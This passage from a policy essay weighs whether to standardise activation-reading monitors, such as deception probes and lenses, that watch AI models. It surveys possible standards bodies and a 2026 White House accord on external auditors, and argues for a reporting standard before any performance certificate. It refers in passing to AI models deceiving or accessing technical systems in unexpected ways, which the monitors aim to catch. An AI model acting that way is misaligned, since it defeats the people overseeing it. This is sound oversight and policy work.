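Reference models may also be much weaker than the models people use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25%. A standards body could reduce this gap by regularly adding the strongest open models to its list.

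These arrangements work best together. A tool could pass its reading tests on reference models, and an on-site or remote tester could then measure detection on the closed model. After small updates, the developer could submit logs, subject to spot checks.

### Bodies that could host a standard

None of the five most obvious hosts appears to have issued requirements for monitors that read activations, but each has published something that would help.

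The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which published the standard for assessing Ada compilers, have a joint committee on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent certifiers already audit companies against it, but it does not cover testing individual tools. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) is closer to what a monitor needs because it covers how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, and a probe is a classifier. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing laboratories and could apply to on-site testers. The main drawback of this route is that an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop.

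A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. This would give a monitor standard legal weight, but it would also make a badly chosen requirement more harmful. The committee missed its original deadline in 2025, and it mainly works on high-risk uses of AI rather than monitors inside general-purpose models.

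The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and a companion profile for generative AI (2024). Both are voluntary guidance, which a product cannot pass or fail. NIST's experience with testing may be more useful. It runs a programme in which accredited laboratories check cryptographic software, partly with known-answer tests. Its staff also ran the tests for TrojAI, the research programme on hidden triggers.

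MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, already runs a benchmark with many of the necessary parts. The first version of AILuminate (2024) graded chatbots' replies on 12 kinds of hazard relative to reference models, and half of its 24,000 prompts were kept secret. The benchmark is based on what a model writes, so MLCommons would have to add access to activations to test concept monitors.

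The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes technical reports on safety practices. Its members control many of the closed models, so they could agree on a file format faster than anyone else. They should not also decide who passes, because the forum would then be certifying its own members. Developers could draft the format there, and MLCommons or NIST could maintain the tests.

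### What the White House Accord requires

Six companies have already promised to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US government's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
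- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

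None of these reports mentions monitors based on activations. One stated aim of the controls is to keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways, which a company could try to do by reading transcripts alone. The reports also don't describe any requirement that the six sets of minimum standards match. But the companies promised in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to agree on a common format.

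### The case for waiting

Interpretability methods are changing quickly. Lindsey explains that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved from focusing on fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

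Individual tools can go out of date within months. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) presented a replacement for the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had only recently introduced. The original lens averages measurements over many token positions, giving equal weight even to those that add mostly noise. The replacement, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings.

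Researchers also disagree about basic premises. Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but if it is right, requirements written around sparse autoencoders could become outdated.

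The tools may also be too weak to certify, since Anthropic's team does not yet consider its activation-to-text tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A certificate could reduce the share of incidents caught if an operator dropped other checks because of it. Suppose human review catches 60% of incidents and a monitor independently catches 50%. Together they catch 80%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If the operator ends human review because the monitor is certified, detection falls to 50%.

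### The case for starting now

A format can outlast the methods it describes. The J++ lens works differently from its predecessor, but it is still a single linear map at each layer, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey could release it as a drop-in replacement. A file containing the hook point's name and the map would have worked for either lens. The standard hook points that Lin describes already work across very different architectures. Tools that translate activations into text would need extra fields for the translating model and for whatever judges its output, but a later version of the format could add them.

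Waiting also loses information, because nobody can recreate a record that a company never kept. A service that logs a million scores a day will have 365 million after a year, and if the log leaves out the threshold or the model's hash, converting it to a better format later will not restore them. The investigation at OpenAI shows how quickly evidence can become unavailable. The main model was already unavailable when outsiders wanted to question it, though a score record made at the time would have survived.

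Changing formats becomes harder as companies build alarms, review tools and audit procedures around their own. The six signatories are due to adopt internal standards by the end of January. If each describes its monitors differently, their auditors will have to learn six systems before they can compare the monitors. Lindsey's update supports this side too, because it argues that evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations has become more urgent.

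### A reporting standard or a performance certificate

People who disagree about whether it is too early for a standard often have different documents in mind. Someone who objects to certifying today's deception probes can still want every probe to come with a hook point and a hash. Supporters of a standard now can also accept that the probes are unreliable.

| | Reporting standard | Performance certificate |
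|---|---|---|
| What people must agree on | Names, required fields and how to calculate error rates | Those, plus the concept, the test cases and a pass mark |
| Access to closed models | Can begin with the developer's logs | Needs on-site or remote testing |
| If methods change | The format gains new fields | The pass mark may need new evidence |
| Likely misuse | A buyer mistakes a completed report for approval | An operator relies on the monitor and drops other checks |

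The remaining disagreement is about how people would treat a report. Sceptics can point to POSIX, where procurement managers assumed a narrow certificate covered more than it did. A company could truthfully advertise a monitor as "standard-compliant" even if it caught only 20% of deception. A reporting standard may also create pressure for a pass mark before there is enough evidence to set one.

But buyers already see impressive numbers without the details they need to interpret them. If reports had to give the detection rate at a fixed threshold, the number of test cases and the result of a text-only classifier, buyers could see that 20%. The standard could also forbid companies from calling a report "certified". Some misunderstandings would remain, but these rules would be an improvement on reporting an AUROC of 0.97 with no explanation.

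On balance, it is therefore better to introduce a reporting standard now and a performance certificate later, at least for detection. A mistake in a reporting format is fairly easy to correct in the next version, but a mistaken pass mark can lead operators to rely on a monitor that does not work. The case for certificates would be much stronger if outside testers had measured monitors on several closed models and the detection rates had held up on hidden cases and after updates. The accord's auditors could start collecting that evidence in 2027, if their contracts let them read activations.
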